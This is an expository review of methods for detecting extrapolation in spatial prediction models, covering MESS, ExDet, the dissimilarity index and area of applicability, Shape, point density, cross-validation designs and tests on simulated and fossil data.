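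The two methods diverge when the model contains curves. In the earlier example, with training sites at 10, 11, 12, 24, 25 and 26 °C, MESS gave a perfect score to a place at 18 °C, in the middle of the gap. A straight line has its lowest leverage there, 0.17, because the data at both ends constrain it. A model with a squared term has a leverage of 3.3, about five times the highest value at any training site, because the data barely constrain how much the curve bends in the gap. Whether a prediction in the gap is extrapolation therefore depends on which shapes the model can fit there.

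*On Extrapolating Past the Range of Observed Data When Making Statistical Predictions* (Conn, Johnson and Boveng, 2015) extended the rule to other kinds of regression by using the prediction variance directly. The researchers tried it on 100 simulated animal populations. When surveys clustered around a base of operations, two of the three model types overestimated total abundance by about 30% on average. When the researchers counted only places that passed the test, the average error was close to zero.

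They then modeled ribbon seals in the Bering Sea. At first, two of the three models predicted implausibly high numbers of seals along the southern edge of the area, mostly in places that failed the test. Many of these places were open water, so the researchers added counts of zero seals where there was almost no ice. With these added, the three models' estimates for the whole area still ranged from about 64,000 to 92,000. For places that passed the test under all three models, the estimates ranged from about 53,000 to 59,000. The true number is unknown, so the closer agreement doesn't necessarily mean the estimates were more accurate.

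A variance test relies on the model's own estimate of its uncertainty. Bouchet and colleagues warn that if the survey data are poor, the variance at the training points is already high, so new places pass the test too easily. Conn and colleagues add that in models of animal counts, variance tends to rise with the prediction, so the test mainly catches predictions that are too high. In models of presence and absence, the test could miss confident predictions far from the data, because the variance of a predicted probability shrinks as the probability approaches 0 or 1.

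### When the middle is empty

ExDet's combination score treats the training mean as the most familiar point. This is sensible if the data form one roughly elliptical cloud, but the mean of a data set may not resemble any point in it.

Suppose we delete the middle training site, at 18 °C and 800 mm. The remaining four form a cold, dry pair and a hot, wet pair. Their mean is still 18 °C and 800 mm, where there is now no site. ExDet gives this point a score of 0, the best possible, while all four training sites score 1, the threshold for novelty. The point is also inside the convex hull, and leverage doesn't flag it either if the model is linear in temperature and rainfall.

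Curved relationships cause a similar problem. Suppose the training sites are at the original five temperatures but get 1,100, 650, 500, 650 and 1,100 mm of rain, so rainfall is lowest at moderate temperatures. The mean is again 18 °C and 800 mm, although the only training site at 18 °C gets 500 mm. Temperature and rainfall are clearly related, but their correlation is zero because the falling and rising halves cancel out. A place at 10 °C and 500 mm therefore scores exactly 1, the same as the training site at 10 °C and 1,100 mm, and ExDet accepts it even though no cold training site is dry. The hull correctly excludes that place but still includes the mean. Using five bins per variable would mark both combinations as novel.

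Bouchet and colleagues list robustness to non-normal data among ExDet's advantages, but they also say that its test for new combinations supports only variables with linear correlations. The second statement is safer to rely on, because a Mahalanobis distance can be calculated for data of any shape, but a short distance indicates a familiar combination only if there are data near the mean.

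## Distance to the nearest training data, and how dense those data are

If we measure distance to individual training points instead of to their mean, an empty region around the mean no longer looks familiar. Mobility-oriented parity already does this by averaging the distances to the nearest 1% of training points. *Predicting into unknown space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2021) uses only the nearest point, but it also weights each variable by how much the model relies on it and derives a cutoff from the model's own validation.

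### The dissimilarity index

Their *dissimilarity index* takes four steps:

1. Standardize each variable by subtracting its training mean and dividing by its training standard deviation.
2. Multiply each standardized variable by its importance to the model. For a random forest, Meyer and Pebesma measured importance by shuffling the variable's values and recording how much the model's squared error rose.
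3. Find the straight-line distance from the new place to the nearest training point.
4. Divide this by the mean distance between all pairs of training points.

An index of 0 means the place matches a training point on every variable with a weight above zero. An index of 1 means the distance to the nearest training point equals the average distance between two training points. The index has no upper limit. Only the ratios between the weights matter, because doubling every weight doubles both distances in the last step and leaves the index unchanged.

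In the running example, the standard deviations are 6.3 °C and 300 mm. P's nearest training site is the middle one, which is 2 °C warmer and 100 mm wetter. These differences are 0.32 and 0.33 standard deviations, so the distance is 0.46 if both variables have equal weight. The ten pairs of training sites are 1.80 apart on average, so P's index is 0.46/1.80, or 0.26. Q is 6 °C hotter than its nearest site and has an index of 0.53. R's nearest site is also the middle one, but R is much farther from it than P is and has an index of 0.70.

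The dissimilarity index changes smoothly at the edge of the training range. At 500 mm of rain, it rises only from 0.898 to 0.905 between 26 and 26.1 °C, where ExDet's score fell sharply.

### A cutoff from cross-validation

Cross-validation splits the training data into groups, called folds, and fits the model repeatedly, each time leaving out one fold and testing on it. The resulting error describes predictions at the distances between the held-out points and the data used for fitting. Meyer and Pebesma reason that it should also hold, on average, for new places that are no farther from the training data than the held-out points were.

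They therefore calculate the index for every training point as well, using the nearest training point outside its own fold. They drop values more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the 75th percentile as outliers. The largest remaining value is the cutoff, and the *area of applicability* is all the places whose index doesn't exceed it.

If each of the five training sites is its own fold, the four outer sites score 0.35, because each has a neighbor with the same rainfall and a temperature that differs by 4 °C. The middle site scores 0.66 and is excluded as an outlier. The cutoff is then 0.35, so P is inside the area of applicability, and Q and R are outside.

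The result for Q depends on the rule used to set the cutoff. In a preprint of the same work, Meyer and Pebesma (2020) set it at the 95th percentile of the training values, after trying six percentiles on simulated data. That rule gives a cutoff of about 0.60 here, and Q would pass. The choice of rule usually matters less with more data. In their case study, with 50 training sites, the cutoff was 0.59 under the old rule and 0.64 under the new one.

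The index detects the gap in the middle of the training data that ExDet missed. After we delete the middle training site, its old position has an index of 0.57, above the cutoff of 0.31, so it counts as novel. But the index doesn't distinguish a point between training sites from one beyond their range. With all five sites restored, a place with 1,100 mm of rain and a temperature of 29 °C has the same index as P, 0.26, and doesn't count as novel. P lies between training sites, but this place is 3 °C hotter than any of them, and MESS would give it a negative score.

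Meyer and Pebesma tested the cutoff on 972 simulated prediction tasks. In each, they calculated an outcome across Europe from climate variables, trained a random forest on 25 to 100 randomly chosen sites, and compared its predictions with the true values. The average error was close to the cross-validation error inside the area of applicability and much higher outside it. In the case study, where the outcome ranged from 0 to 1, the root mean square error was 0.07 inside and 0.44 outside, compared with a cross-validation estimate of 0.08.

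The index was less useful for ranking places within the area of applicability by their error. When used to predict how the error varied there, it had an average R² of only 0.21 across the 972 tasks. The researchers expect an even weaker relationship in real applications where the variables don't predict the outcome well, because gaps in the training data then account for a smaller part of the error.

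Outside ecology, *Watching Trade from Space* (2026), which estimates trade at seaports from satellite images, found a modest relationship between the dissimilarity index and prediction error. Across 60 random splits of the U.S. ports into halves, the rank correlation between the index and the error on held-out ports averaged 0.25 and was positive in 56 splits. The study then applied the model to 35 Russian ports. None exceeded the largest dissimilarity among the U.S. ports, but 33 were in the farthest quarter of that range, which a record of only whether each port passed would not show.

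### What the importance weights change

Now suppose the model uses only temperature, so rainfall has a weight of zero. R is 2 °C from the sites at 22 °C and 26 °C, and the training sites are 8 °C apart on average, so R's index is 0.25. Each training site is 4 °C from its nearest neighbor, so the cutoff is 0.50.

| Site | Index, equal weights | Index, temperature only |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.26 | 0.25 |
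| Q | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| R | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Cutoff | 0.35 | 0.50 |

R now counts as supported, although neither its climate nor the training data has changed, because the result depends on which variables the model uses. If a model has learned the rule "present above 15 °C" and its training data include the species at both 22 °C and 26 °C, a site at 24 °C is ordinary under that rule.

The rule may still be wrong. If the species needs rain, the model's prediction of "present" at R is false, and the low index does not reveal the error. A model that uses only rainfall would predict "absent" there, with an even lower index of 0.14. Two contradictory predictions can therefore both have a close training neighbor. The index shows whether a prediction has support given the variables the model relies on, but not whether those are the right variables.

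Duplicates can also distort the cutoff, as in the rainfall-only model. The four outer sites form two pairs with identical rainfall, so each scores 0. The middle site is again an outlier, and the cutoff is 0. P now fails with an index of 0.28, while Q passes because its rainfall exactly matches that of two training sites.

Zero weights occur in practice. In *Area of applicability of spatial prediction models*, Meyer (2026) trains a random forest on 20 simulated sites with six climate variables. Two measures of summer heat have weights of about 18 and 17, and two other variables have weights below 4. Rainfall in the driest month and rainfall in the coldest quarter both have zero weight, so even extreme values of these two variables cannot make a place count as novel.

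Yet the formula for the simulated outcome contains both. One of its terms divides the squared rainfall of the wettest month by the squared rainfall of the driest month, and then by the rainfall of the coldest quarter. With 100, 40 and 150 mm respectively, the term is about 0.04. The model's typical error is about 3,000, so using the term would not have noticeably improved the random forest's predictions. But the term grows without limit as the driest month's rainfall approaches zero, and the index would not change. The soil pH example had the same problem.

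There is some evidence that the weights help on balance. In Meyer and Pebesma's case study, the correlation between the index and the true error was 0.71 with importance weights and 0.62 without them. But the case study used a single simulated map, and the outcome depended on only some of the model's 19 variables, which favors a method that discounts the rest.

There are also several ways to measure importance. *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests* (2026) applied the index across the Carpathian Mountains and measured importance by "gain", which is how much each variable improves the splits in a set of decision trees. Meyer and Pebesma acknowledge that different importance measures produce different areas of applicability, and recommend whichever measure is most accurate for the algorithm.

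Distances also depend on the scale of each variable. A random forest splits variables at thresholds, so replacing rainfall with its logarithm leaves the model essentially unchanged but changes the distances. The step from 50 to 100 mm is as large as the step from 1,000 to 1,050 mm in millimeters, but about 14 times as large on a logarithmic scale. Two researchers with practically the same model could therefore map different areas of applicability.

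Weighting works best when each variable has one meaning. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) applied the index to lists of numbers that neural networks compute from satellite data for each 10-meter square of land. A single number can mix unrelated properties. In their hypothetical example, one number is high for both water and trees, so a lake could appear close to the training data of a model trained on forests. They tried splitting the lists into more specific features before measuring distance, but concluded that the method was not yet reliable enough for practical use.

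### Shape, an unweighted alternative

A measure called *Shape* also uses the nearest training point but leaves out the importance weights. Its formula is

Shape = 100 × (Mahalanobis distance to the nearest training point) / (mean Mahalanobis distance from the training points to their center)

A score of 100 means that the distance to the nearest training point equals the average distance from the training points to their center. P scores 29, Q scores 265 and R scores 398.

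Even which site is nearest depends on the measure. For R, the nearest site under Shape is the cold, dry one at 14 °C and 500 mm. Under the dissimilarity index, the middle site is nearest when the variables are weighted equally, and the sites at 22 °C and 26 °C are nearest when only temperature counts.

Shape uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the correlation between variables. A place at 20 °C and 700 mm is 2 °C warmer and 100 mm drier than the middle site, while P is also 100 mm drier but 2 °C cooler. With equal weights, the dissimilarity index is 0.26 for both. Shape gives the warmer place 106 and P only 29, because hotter sites in the training data are wetter. Meyer and Pebesma's software can also use the Mahalanobis distance, but according to its manual, Meyer, Milà and colleagues (2026), *'caret' Applications for Spatial-Temporal Models*, only the straight-line distance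 has been tested.

Shape has no default cutoff. Its developers tried values from 20 to 300 in a comparison on 760 simulated species. R is too far away under all of these, but P fails at 20 and Q passes at 300. This flexibility helps a user who has a reason to be strict or lenient, such as knowing how much heat the species tolerates. Otherwise, the cutoff is arbitrary and, unlike the one for the area of applicability, has no connection to a measured error.

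The paper that introduced Shape argues that importance weights may distort distances and make them depend on the type of model and its settings. This is impractical for ecologists who combine many algorithms. For example, the six algorithms fitted to the privet data could produce six different maps of novelty for the same climates.

Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of local training data point densities*, consider such differences reasonable because models that weight variables differently also predict differently. That seems right for judging a particular model's prediction, as long as nobody takes a low index as evidence that the model uses the right variables. An unweighted distance is better for finding climates that nobody has sampled, since a variable may matter there even if the current model ignores it.

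### Counting similar training points

As with ExDet, a single training point can make a place look familiar. Suppose we again add a sixth training site at 26 °C and 500 mm, and return to equal weights. R's index falls from 0.70 to 0.19. The new site is also far from the other five, so its own index in cross-validation is high, which raises the cutoff from 0.35 to 0.86. Q, with an index of 0.49, is now below the cutoff too, although the new site adds no information about 32 °C.

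Schumacher and colleagues address the first of these problems with *local point density*, the number of training points within the cutoff distance of a new place. In the original example with equal weights, the density is 1 at P and 0 at Q and R. Places outside the area of applicability always have a density of 0. Inside it, the density distinguishes a place with one similar training point from a place with dozens, even if the nearest point is equally far from both.

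They tested this on a simulated outcome across Europe, which they calculated from six climate variables. They trained one random forest on 19 climate variables at 100 random sites, and another on the same variables at ten clusters of ten sites, with each site within 100 km of its cluster's starting point. Because the outcome was simulated, they knew the true error at all 82,405 grid cells.

| | Random sites | Clustered sites |
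|---|---|---|
| Typical error in cross-validation | 0.054 | 0.105 |
| Typical error, all of Europe | 0.101 | 0.109 |
| Typical error, inside the area of applicability | 0.044 | 0.078 |
| Share of Europe inside | 90% | 96% |
| Cutoff for the dissimilarity index | 0.411 | 0.771 |
| Mean local point density | 18 | 31 |
| R² for predicting error from distance | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| R² for predicting error from density | 0.74 | 0.71 |

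Excluding a small part of the map removed much of the error. With random sites, the typical error calculated from the figures is about 0.29 in the excluded tenth of Europe, more than six times the error elsewhere.

The researchers used the cross-validation results to fit one curve that predicts error from distance and another that predicts it from density, then checked both against the true errors inside the area of applicability. The density-based curve did better with both samples, and the places where the distance-based curve was most wrong tended to have few similar training points.

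These R² values are for groups of places with similar distances or densities, so they overstate how well either measure predicts the error at a single place. The groups also differ between the two measures, which makes their R² values less directly comparable. With random sites, the predicted error typically differed from the true error by 0.011 using density and 0.013 using distance, a small improvement. Density had a larger advantage with clustered sites (0.020 against 0.030), but its curve greatly overestimated the error in some areas. These results come from one simulated outcome, with one random and one clustered sample of sites.

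Schumacher and colleagues also mapped the number of plant species across South America from 703 survey sites. In the western Amazon, the nearest training point was often close but few others were, so predictions there look less reliable by density than by distance. Nobody knows the true number of species at every place on the map, so it's unclear whether those predictions are actually worse.

A high density can mislead as well. The count includes every row of the training data, even those that aren't observations. In the cane toad study, background points in the unsurveyed north would have increased the density there. The count also ignores the outcomes at the similar sites. If the species is present at five similar sites and absent at five, the density is 10, but presence and absence are about equally likely.

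### Why the clustered sample covered more of the map

The clustered sites came from only ten parts of Europe, but they produced the larger area of applicability because the cutoff rose from 0.411 to 0.771. The researchers chose the folds so that the map distances between held-out sites and the remaining training sites resembled those between the places to be predicted and the training sites. For a clustered sample, this means testing on sites far from the rest of the data. The nearest training point outside the fold was then usually less similar, which raised the cutoff.

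More of Europe passed because the standard was looser, and the error inside the area was larger, at 0.078 compared with 0.044 for the random sites. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which random folds give a very high accuracy that applies only to a limited area. The size of an area of applicability is therefore meaningful only together with the error expected inside it.

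The cutoff also affects the density, because it sets how close a training point must be to count as similar. Both samples had 100 sites, but the average place had 31 similar sites in the clustered sample and 18 in the random one. Within each sample, places with more similar sites had smaller errors, yet the clustered sample had the larger error overall despite its higher average density. A density of 20 can therefore go with different errors in different samples. The density would also roughly double if researchers collected twice as many sites from the same climates and kept the cutoff unchanged.

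## Where a validation score applies

The choice of folds in cross-validation affects both a model's score and the cutoff for its area of applicability. With different folds, the same model trained on the same data can look good or almost useless, and ecologists disagree about which result to report.

A validation score averages the model's errors over the test cases, but a user needs the average over the cases where the model will be used. *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (Brenning and Suesse, 2026) treats both as averages over prediction tasks, each described by the conditions at a place and the place's distance from the training data. If the test has the same mix of tasks as the map the model is used to make, the two averages agree.

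The mix of locations near to and far from the training data matters because errors usually grow with distance from that data. The test cases and the map often have different mixes because researchers sample the places they can reach, while a map covers everywhere. Suppose a model's average error is 5 units near its training sites and 20 units far from them. If 90% of the test cases are near those sites but only 20% of the map is, the validation score is 6.5, which is correct for the test cases, but the average error across the map is 17.

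This problem disappears if the error is the same everywhere or if the sites are a large random sample of the map. A small random sample can miss unusual places by chance, as the 100 random sites did in Schumacher and colleagues' simulation. *Consistent Validation for Predictive Methods in Spatial Settings* (2024) proves that the error on held-out sites can fail to approach the error at the places of interest, even as the sites fill the area more and more densely. A single average over the held-out sites can't match the error at several places that differ in difficulty.

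### Random folds on clustered sites

*Random cross-validation* assigns sites to folds at random. Suppose 100 sites form ten clusters of ten and are split into ten folds of ten. For each held-out site, on average about eight of the nine other sites in its cluster are in the training data. The test therefore measures how well the model predicts sites close to those it was trained on.

*Spatial cross-validation* holds out whole blocks or clusters of neighboring sites. In a buffered version, researchers hold out one site and drop every training site within a set distance of it.

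Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, compared these methods on forest biomass, the mass of living trees above ground. They combined measurements of 11.8 million trees in central Africa into squares 1 km wide, then trained a random forest on 36 satellite, climate, terrain and soil variables.

| Test | R² | Typical error (tonnes per hectare) |
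|---|---|---|
| Random folds | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| 44 spatial clusters | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Predicting the training average everywhere | – | 82 |

In the spatial test, the model was barely better than predicting the average. In the buffered test, its R² fell from 0.50 with no buffer to about 0.15 with a 50 km buffer and almost zero beyond 100 km.

Much of the apparent skill came from information about location. A model that used only latitude and longitude did about as well at every buffer distance. The 36 variables did not include coordinates, but Ploton and colleagues could use them together to predict a square's position with a typical error of about 25 km.

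In the buffered test, the researchers used only test squares whose values stayed within the range of the remaining training data, even with the largest buffer. MESS would not have given any of these squares a negative score, so values outside the training range don't explain the drop. New combinations of values may explain part of it, since a range check doesn't rule them out.

Modelers often check for this kind of problem by looking for a spatial pattern in a model's errors, but that check also failed, because the errors showed no pattern after random cross-validation. The problem isn't limited to biomass. A global map of soil nematodes had a reported R² of 0.86, and Ploton and colleagues reached 0.80 on the same data with coordinates alone.

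### The case for a probability sample

In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) agree that random cross-validation is too optimistic when sites are clustered. But they argue that spatial cross-validation is too pessimistic, because it tests only places far from the training data, while a map also includes places nearby.

The recommended way to test a map's accuracy is a *probability sample*. Researchers visit new places chosen at random, and every place on the map has a known, nonzero chance of being chosen. The sample gives an unbiased estimate of the map's accuracy. Some of the chosen places will be close to training sites, but only in proportion to how much of the map is close to them, so researchers don't need to keep test and training sites apart.

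To test this, Wadoux and colleagues treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon basin, 928 by 1,642 km, as the truth. They drew 500 training samples of 500 sites each under each of three designs (an evenly spaced grid, random sites and clusters). A separate probability sample gave unbiased estimates of the error under all three. Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased for the grid and the random sites, but too optimistic for the clusters. The two spatial methods were too pessimistic under every design, the buffered one severely.

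The buffer was 350 km wide, which probably explains much of this pessimism. With 500 random sites across the mapped area, the average place is only about 28 km from the nearest site, so the buffered test measured errors at distances that hardly occur on the map.

Ploton and colleagues measured how well a model predicts far from its data, while Wadoux and colleagues measured the average error on a particular map. Someone who uses the African model between surveyed plots in a logging concession would want the score from random folds, but would want the spatial score for a site 100 km from the nearest plot.

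A probability sample is the best way to estimate a map's average error when researchers can collect one. Wadoux and colleagues accept that this isn't always feasible, and nobody can yet sample the climate of 2100. An unbiased estimate of the average error can also hide a region with large errors, unless the sample includes enough places there to estimate that region's error separately.

### Matching the test to the map

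Without a probability sample, researchers can try to make the test resemble the map. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, introduced *k-fold nearest-neighbor distance matching* (kNNDM), which works as follows:

1. Measure how far each place on the map is from its nearest training site.
2. Compare these distances with those between each training site and its nearest neighbor. If the training sites are not clustered by this measure, use random folds.
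3. Otherwise, group neighboring sites into clusters and combine the clusters into folds, trying many different numbers of clusters.
4. Keep the folds whose test distances best match the distances on the map.

The mismatch, *W*, is the area between the cumulative curves of the two sets of distances. If both sets are the same size, this equals the average difference after sorting each set. An invented example with four distances in each set shows how it works:

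| | Distances to nearest training site (km) | *W* (km) |
|---|---|---|
| Places on the map | 10, 20, 30, 40 | |
| Random folds | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 22.5 |
| Large spatial blocks | 50, 60, 70, 80 | 40 |
| Matched folds | 10, 15, 30, 45 | 2.5 |

Linnenbrink and colleagues tested the method on a simulated outcome across the Iberian Peninsula, with five sampling patterns from regular to strongly clustered. Its accuracy estimates were reasonably reliable for all five. A closer match gave a better estimate. Across many ways of choosing folds, *W* explained 60 to 73% of the variation in how far the estimated accuracy was from the true accuracy.

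These are distances on the map, which are a poor guide to whether a climate is new to a model. But they can partly stand in for important variables the model lacks, because neighboring places tend to share soils, histories and species that nobody measured. A distance in predictor space can't do this. In central Africa, the biomass model failed 100 km from its data even though every measured variable was within its training range.

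Brenning and Suesse change which cases to test and also reweight the results. In the example with errors of 5 and 20, weighting the near cases at 20% and the far cases at 80% raises the score from 6.5 to 17, the correct value for the map. Their method matches several properties of the map at once, including distance and environmental conditions. In their simulations, weighting removed most or nearly all of the bias when the test cases covered the conditions on the map. The correction can also lower the error estimate. For nitrogen dioxide pollution in Germany, they found that ordinary cross-validation can overestimate the error because the monitoring stations don't represent the whole country.

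Weighting can't help if the test contains no far cases, so Brenning and Suesse create some with buffers of different widths. The score is also less reliable when there are few far cases. If 10 of 100 test cases are far away, those 10 would carry 80% of the weight. De Bruin, Brus and colleagues (2022) had earlier tried to correct for clustering in *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation*, with methods that included weighting by how densely each area was sampled. Linnenbrink and colleagues report that the resulting estimates were considerably too high or too low for some sampling designs.

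In May 2026, *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* urged ecologists to adopt matching and weighting, which it called *prediction-domain adaptive evaluation*. Its three authors, two of whom had helped develop kNNDM, repeated the Amazon simulation with random and clustered sites. They added one design that left some areas unsampled and another that put all the training sites in a separate region, and ran each design 100 times.

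Random folds worked well for random sites but often underestimated the error when sites were clustered. Spatial blocks overestimated it when sites were spread randomly or almost randomly. kNNDM was reliable for every design except the separate region, where even kNNDM and spatial blocks underestimated the error. No division of the training sites can reproduce conditions that none of them have. The estimates were closer to the true error when the researchers counted only places inside the area of applicability, so matched folds don't replace a check for novelty.

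### Stricter tests of learned embeddings

The choice of test can also change which model looks best. In *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests*, Ratsakatika, Zotta and colleagues (2026) mapped old-growth forest in Romania's Făgăraș Mountains. They compared models that used ordinary satellite measurements with models that used TESSERA or AlphaEarth embeddings (numbers that neural networks compute from such measurements). All the models also used terrain and distance to roads.

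The researchers divided the labeled forest parcels into six spatial blocks and tested the models with and without a 10 km buffer around the held-out block. Their main score combines the share of old-growth parcels a model finds with the share of its finds that are correct. Guessing would score 0.21 and a perfect model would score 1.

| | No buffer | 10 km buffer |
|---|---|---|
| TESSERA's score | 0.84 | 0.73 |
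| TESSERA's lead over ordinary satellite features | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| TESSERA's lead over AlphaEarth | 0.08 | 0.03 |

With the buffer, the 95% intervals for both of TESSERA's leads included zero. They also included 0.08, so it is uncertain whether TESSERA kept its advantage. The satellite data were still useful, since adding any of the three sets to terrain and road distance raised the score by 0.21 to 0.25 with the buffer.

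A buffer also leaves less data for training, which could lower the score by itself. To check this, the researchers removed the same number of parcels at random. Removing half the training data this way lowered the score by less than 0.04, so the loss of nearby parcels probably explains most of the drop from 0.84 to 0.73.

Ratsakatika and colleagues use the unbuffered score for their map of the study area, where unlabeled parcels lie among labeled ones. They use the buffered scores to compare models, since a model used elsewhere won't have labeled parcels nearby. The area of applicability covered 98.4% of the forest in the study area and 65.0% of the forest across the Carpathians, but only 18.3% of Carpathian forest below 400 m. They didn't test accuracy outside the study area, so none of the scores is confirmed there.

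Test cases can also be easier than the rest of the map for reasons other than distance. The labeled parcels, which cover about 31% of the forest in the study area, were either forest that experts had confirmed as virgin or nearly virgin, or stands with a recorded average age of 80 years or less. Older stands without expert confirmation had no label and are probably harder to classify, so even 0.84 may be too high for the whole study area.

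In *OCELOT*, a study from Google, embeddings looked more useful under a harder test. Van Merriënboer, Harrell and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 2 billion records of 100,000 species to predict which species people are likely to record at a place. They held out blocks of four sizes and scored how well the model ranked places for each species, from 0 for a random ranking to 1 for a perfect one.

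| Approximate block width | Skill |
|---|---|
| 10 km | 0.164 |
| 40 km | 0.137 |
| 150 km | 0.101 |
| 600 km | 0.057 |

Adding AlphaEarth embeddings to a model that used only coordinates raised average skill across the four block sizes by 51%, from 0.076 to 0.115, and raised skill on the largest blocks by 68%. But on a standard test of species identification at the kinds of places people usually visit, the embeddings raised accuracy only from 86.2% to 86.4%. Earlier researchers had relied on tests like this and concluded that environmental inputs added almost nothing to coordinates.

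The two studies are compatible because they compared embeddings with different alternatives. Coordinates help little far from the training data, but ordinary satellite measurements still describe the forest there.

The 600 km figure overstates how far the model had to extrapolate. Van Merriënboer and colleagues removed the training data inside each held-out block but left no buffer around it. In a square block 600 km wide, more than half the area is within 100 km of an edge, and most neighboring blocks were in the training data. The embeddings also stay correlated over about 1,500 km. Because the held-out blocks were scored only where someone had recorded a species, the test didn't cover places nobody has visited.

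### Reporting the region with the score

Readers can't tell which of these situations a score describes unless the researchers report how they tested the model. *STeMP* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and colleagues, July 2026) is a reporting protocol designed to make this information easier to find. It has sections for general information, the model, and the prediction if there is one. These cover the sampling design, the validation method, the area of the map, and any method for marking places that the training data don't cover, such as MESS or the area of applicability.

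Their example is a map of plant species richness in South America with an R² of 0.7. This might seem good enough for planning, but the sites were clustered and the score came from random folds, so it probably applies only near the sites. The protocol's software can detect this mismatch and display a warning. It also has warnings for:

- test data that leaked into training
- clustered data with no estimate of uncertainty
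- inputs that mainly encode location, when they are inappropriate or the researchers didn't select their inputs carefully

A warning means the choice needs justification, though it may have been deliberate. The absence of a warning is weaker evidence, because the software judges clustering by distance on the map and would give no warning about evenly spaced sites that all miss a rare soil type.

The same problem arises in data that isn't spatial. *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection for Two-Phase Pipelines* (2026) explains that two pressure recordings made at the same flow rates are more alike than two made seconds apart at different flow rates. A fair test of a model on new flow rates therefore holds out every recording from one set of flow rates at a time. The study also cites research on human movement in which a model's score fell from 0.91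 to 0.66 when the researchers held out all the data from a participant together. Someone testing a safety monitor could likewise hold out all examples of a type of failure.

The gap between random and grouped splits isn't always large. In *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (2026), it was 4.1 percentage points. Researchers have to measure it for each use, because it depends on the data and on how new cases will differ from old ones.

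A score should therefore come with a description of the inputs it applies to. The old-growth model would have a score of 0.84 for parcels that resemble the labeled ones and lie among them, and 0.73 for similar parcels in the same mountains but at least 10 km from the training data. The rest of the Carpathians would have no measured score, and 35% of the range's forest would be marked as outside the area of applicability.

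## How well novelty predicts error in ecology

Marking part of a map as outside the training support is useful only if the model does worse there. Ecologists have tested this in two ways. Some simulate species, so they know the right answer everywhere. Others use real outcomes from conditions the model hasn't seen, such as an ocean heatwave or the last ice age.

### Setting flagged predictions to zero

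The developers of Shape, the unweighted distance to the nearest training point, ran the largest controlled comparison. They used 760 virtual species whose climate requirements they knew exactly. About half tolerated a broad range of climates and the rest a narrow one. Only some had spread to all their suitable habitat. The researchers trained six algorithms on each species, using either 20 or 100 presence records plus pseudo-absences, which produced 4,560 models. Each model predicted suitability, from 0 to 1, at 584,521 grid cells around the world. The typical error (root mean square error) averaged 0.248.

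They then applied six novelty measures: MESS, MOP, ExDet, environmental overlap, the area of applicability and Shape. They set the predicted suitability to zero wherever a measure flagged a place as novel, and the average error fell to 0.119. The first four measures gave similar improvements, and the area of applicability did about as well or worse. Shape's results depended on its cutoff. Strict cutoffs worked better for species with narrow niches, and lenient ones for species with broad niches, especially those that had not yet reached all their habitat.

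Shape had the lowest error most often, but that is weak evidence that it is the best measure. The researchers tried several cutoffs for Shape and only one for each of the others, so Shape had more chances to have the lowest error. Picking the best cutoff afterwards also requires knowing the species' true niche, which nobody knows for a real species.

Cutting the error in half is weaker evidence that novelty measures find bad predictions than it looks, because most of the world is unsuitable for most species and any rule that turns predictions into zeros will often be right. Suppose a measure flags 100 places, five of which are perfect habitat and 95 of which are uninhabitable, and the model predicts 0.25 for all of them. The root-mean-square error is 0.30. Setting all 100 predictions to zero lowers it to 0.22, although the new map still does not distinguish the five good places from the rest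 and now wrongly rules out those five.

The extreme version of this rule is to predict zero everywhere. If 1.4% of the world were perfect for a species and the rest uninhabitable, that would give an error of about 0.12 without any model. Real niches are less clear-cut, so the novelty measures may still have helped. But the before-and-after averages don't show whether error fell because the measures identified bad predictions or because more predictions were set to zero. It would help to compare the original errors inside and outside the flagged areas, or to set an equal number of randomly chosen places to zero. Two results suggest that much of the improvement came from the added zeros. Four quite different measures gave similar gains, and predictions for species with narrow niches were best with strict cutoffs, which produce the most zeros.

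Qiao, Feng and colleagues (2019) counted missed suitable places and wrongly accepted unsuitable places separately in *An evaluation of transferability of ecological niche models*. They simulated 16 species in mainland Eurasia and, for each species, divided the continent into six regions with equal shares of the species' suitable area. They trained 11 algorithms on one region at a time and tested them on the other five. Their score, the *true skill statistic*, is the share of suitable places classified correctly plus the share of unsuitable places classified correctly, minus 1. A model that classifies every place as unsuitable scores 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, however rare the species is.

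All 11 algorithms did well in conditions that overlapped with the training data. They did worse on new combinations of familiar values and worse still on values outside the training range. Outside that range, the scores of six algorithms, including BIOCLIM, fell almost to zero, which is little better than guessing. These six still rejected most unsuitable places but missed most of the suitable ones. BIOCLIM treats everything outside its box as unsuitable, so its score measures how well the rule "flagged means unsuitable" works when both kinds of mistake count equally. The other five algorithms stayed better than guessing. In novel conditions, Maxent generally found more of the suitable places than any other algorithm, but it also wrongly accepted more of the unsuitable ones.

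### Pollen, mammals and plants abroad

Fossil pollen provides real outcomes from climates that no longer exist. In *How will climate novelty influence ecological forecasts?*, Fitzpatrick, Lorenz and colleagues (2018) used 21,000 years of pollen records to show that the skill of ecological models declined as the climate became more novel. Sang and Hamann's (2019) models accurately reproduced how common species had been in most past plant communities, but failed to predict what was distinctive about the communities that have no modern counterpart. However, these communities are novel outcomes, and a forecaster could have flagged them in advance only if their climates were novel too.

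*Collinearity in ecological niche modeling* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2019) found a much smaller effect using real records of 22 North American carnivores and nine Australian marsupials. The researchers divided each species' records into four groups, trained Maxent on three and tested it on the fourth. When the fourth group came from a separate area instead of being mixed in with the others, AUROC fell by 0.05 from about 0.69, and the share of known presences that the models correctly predicted fell by 0.08 from about 0.90.

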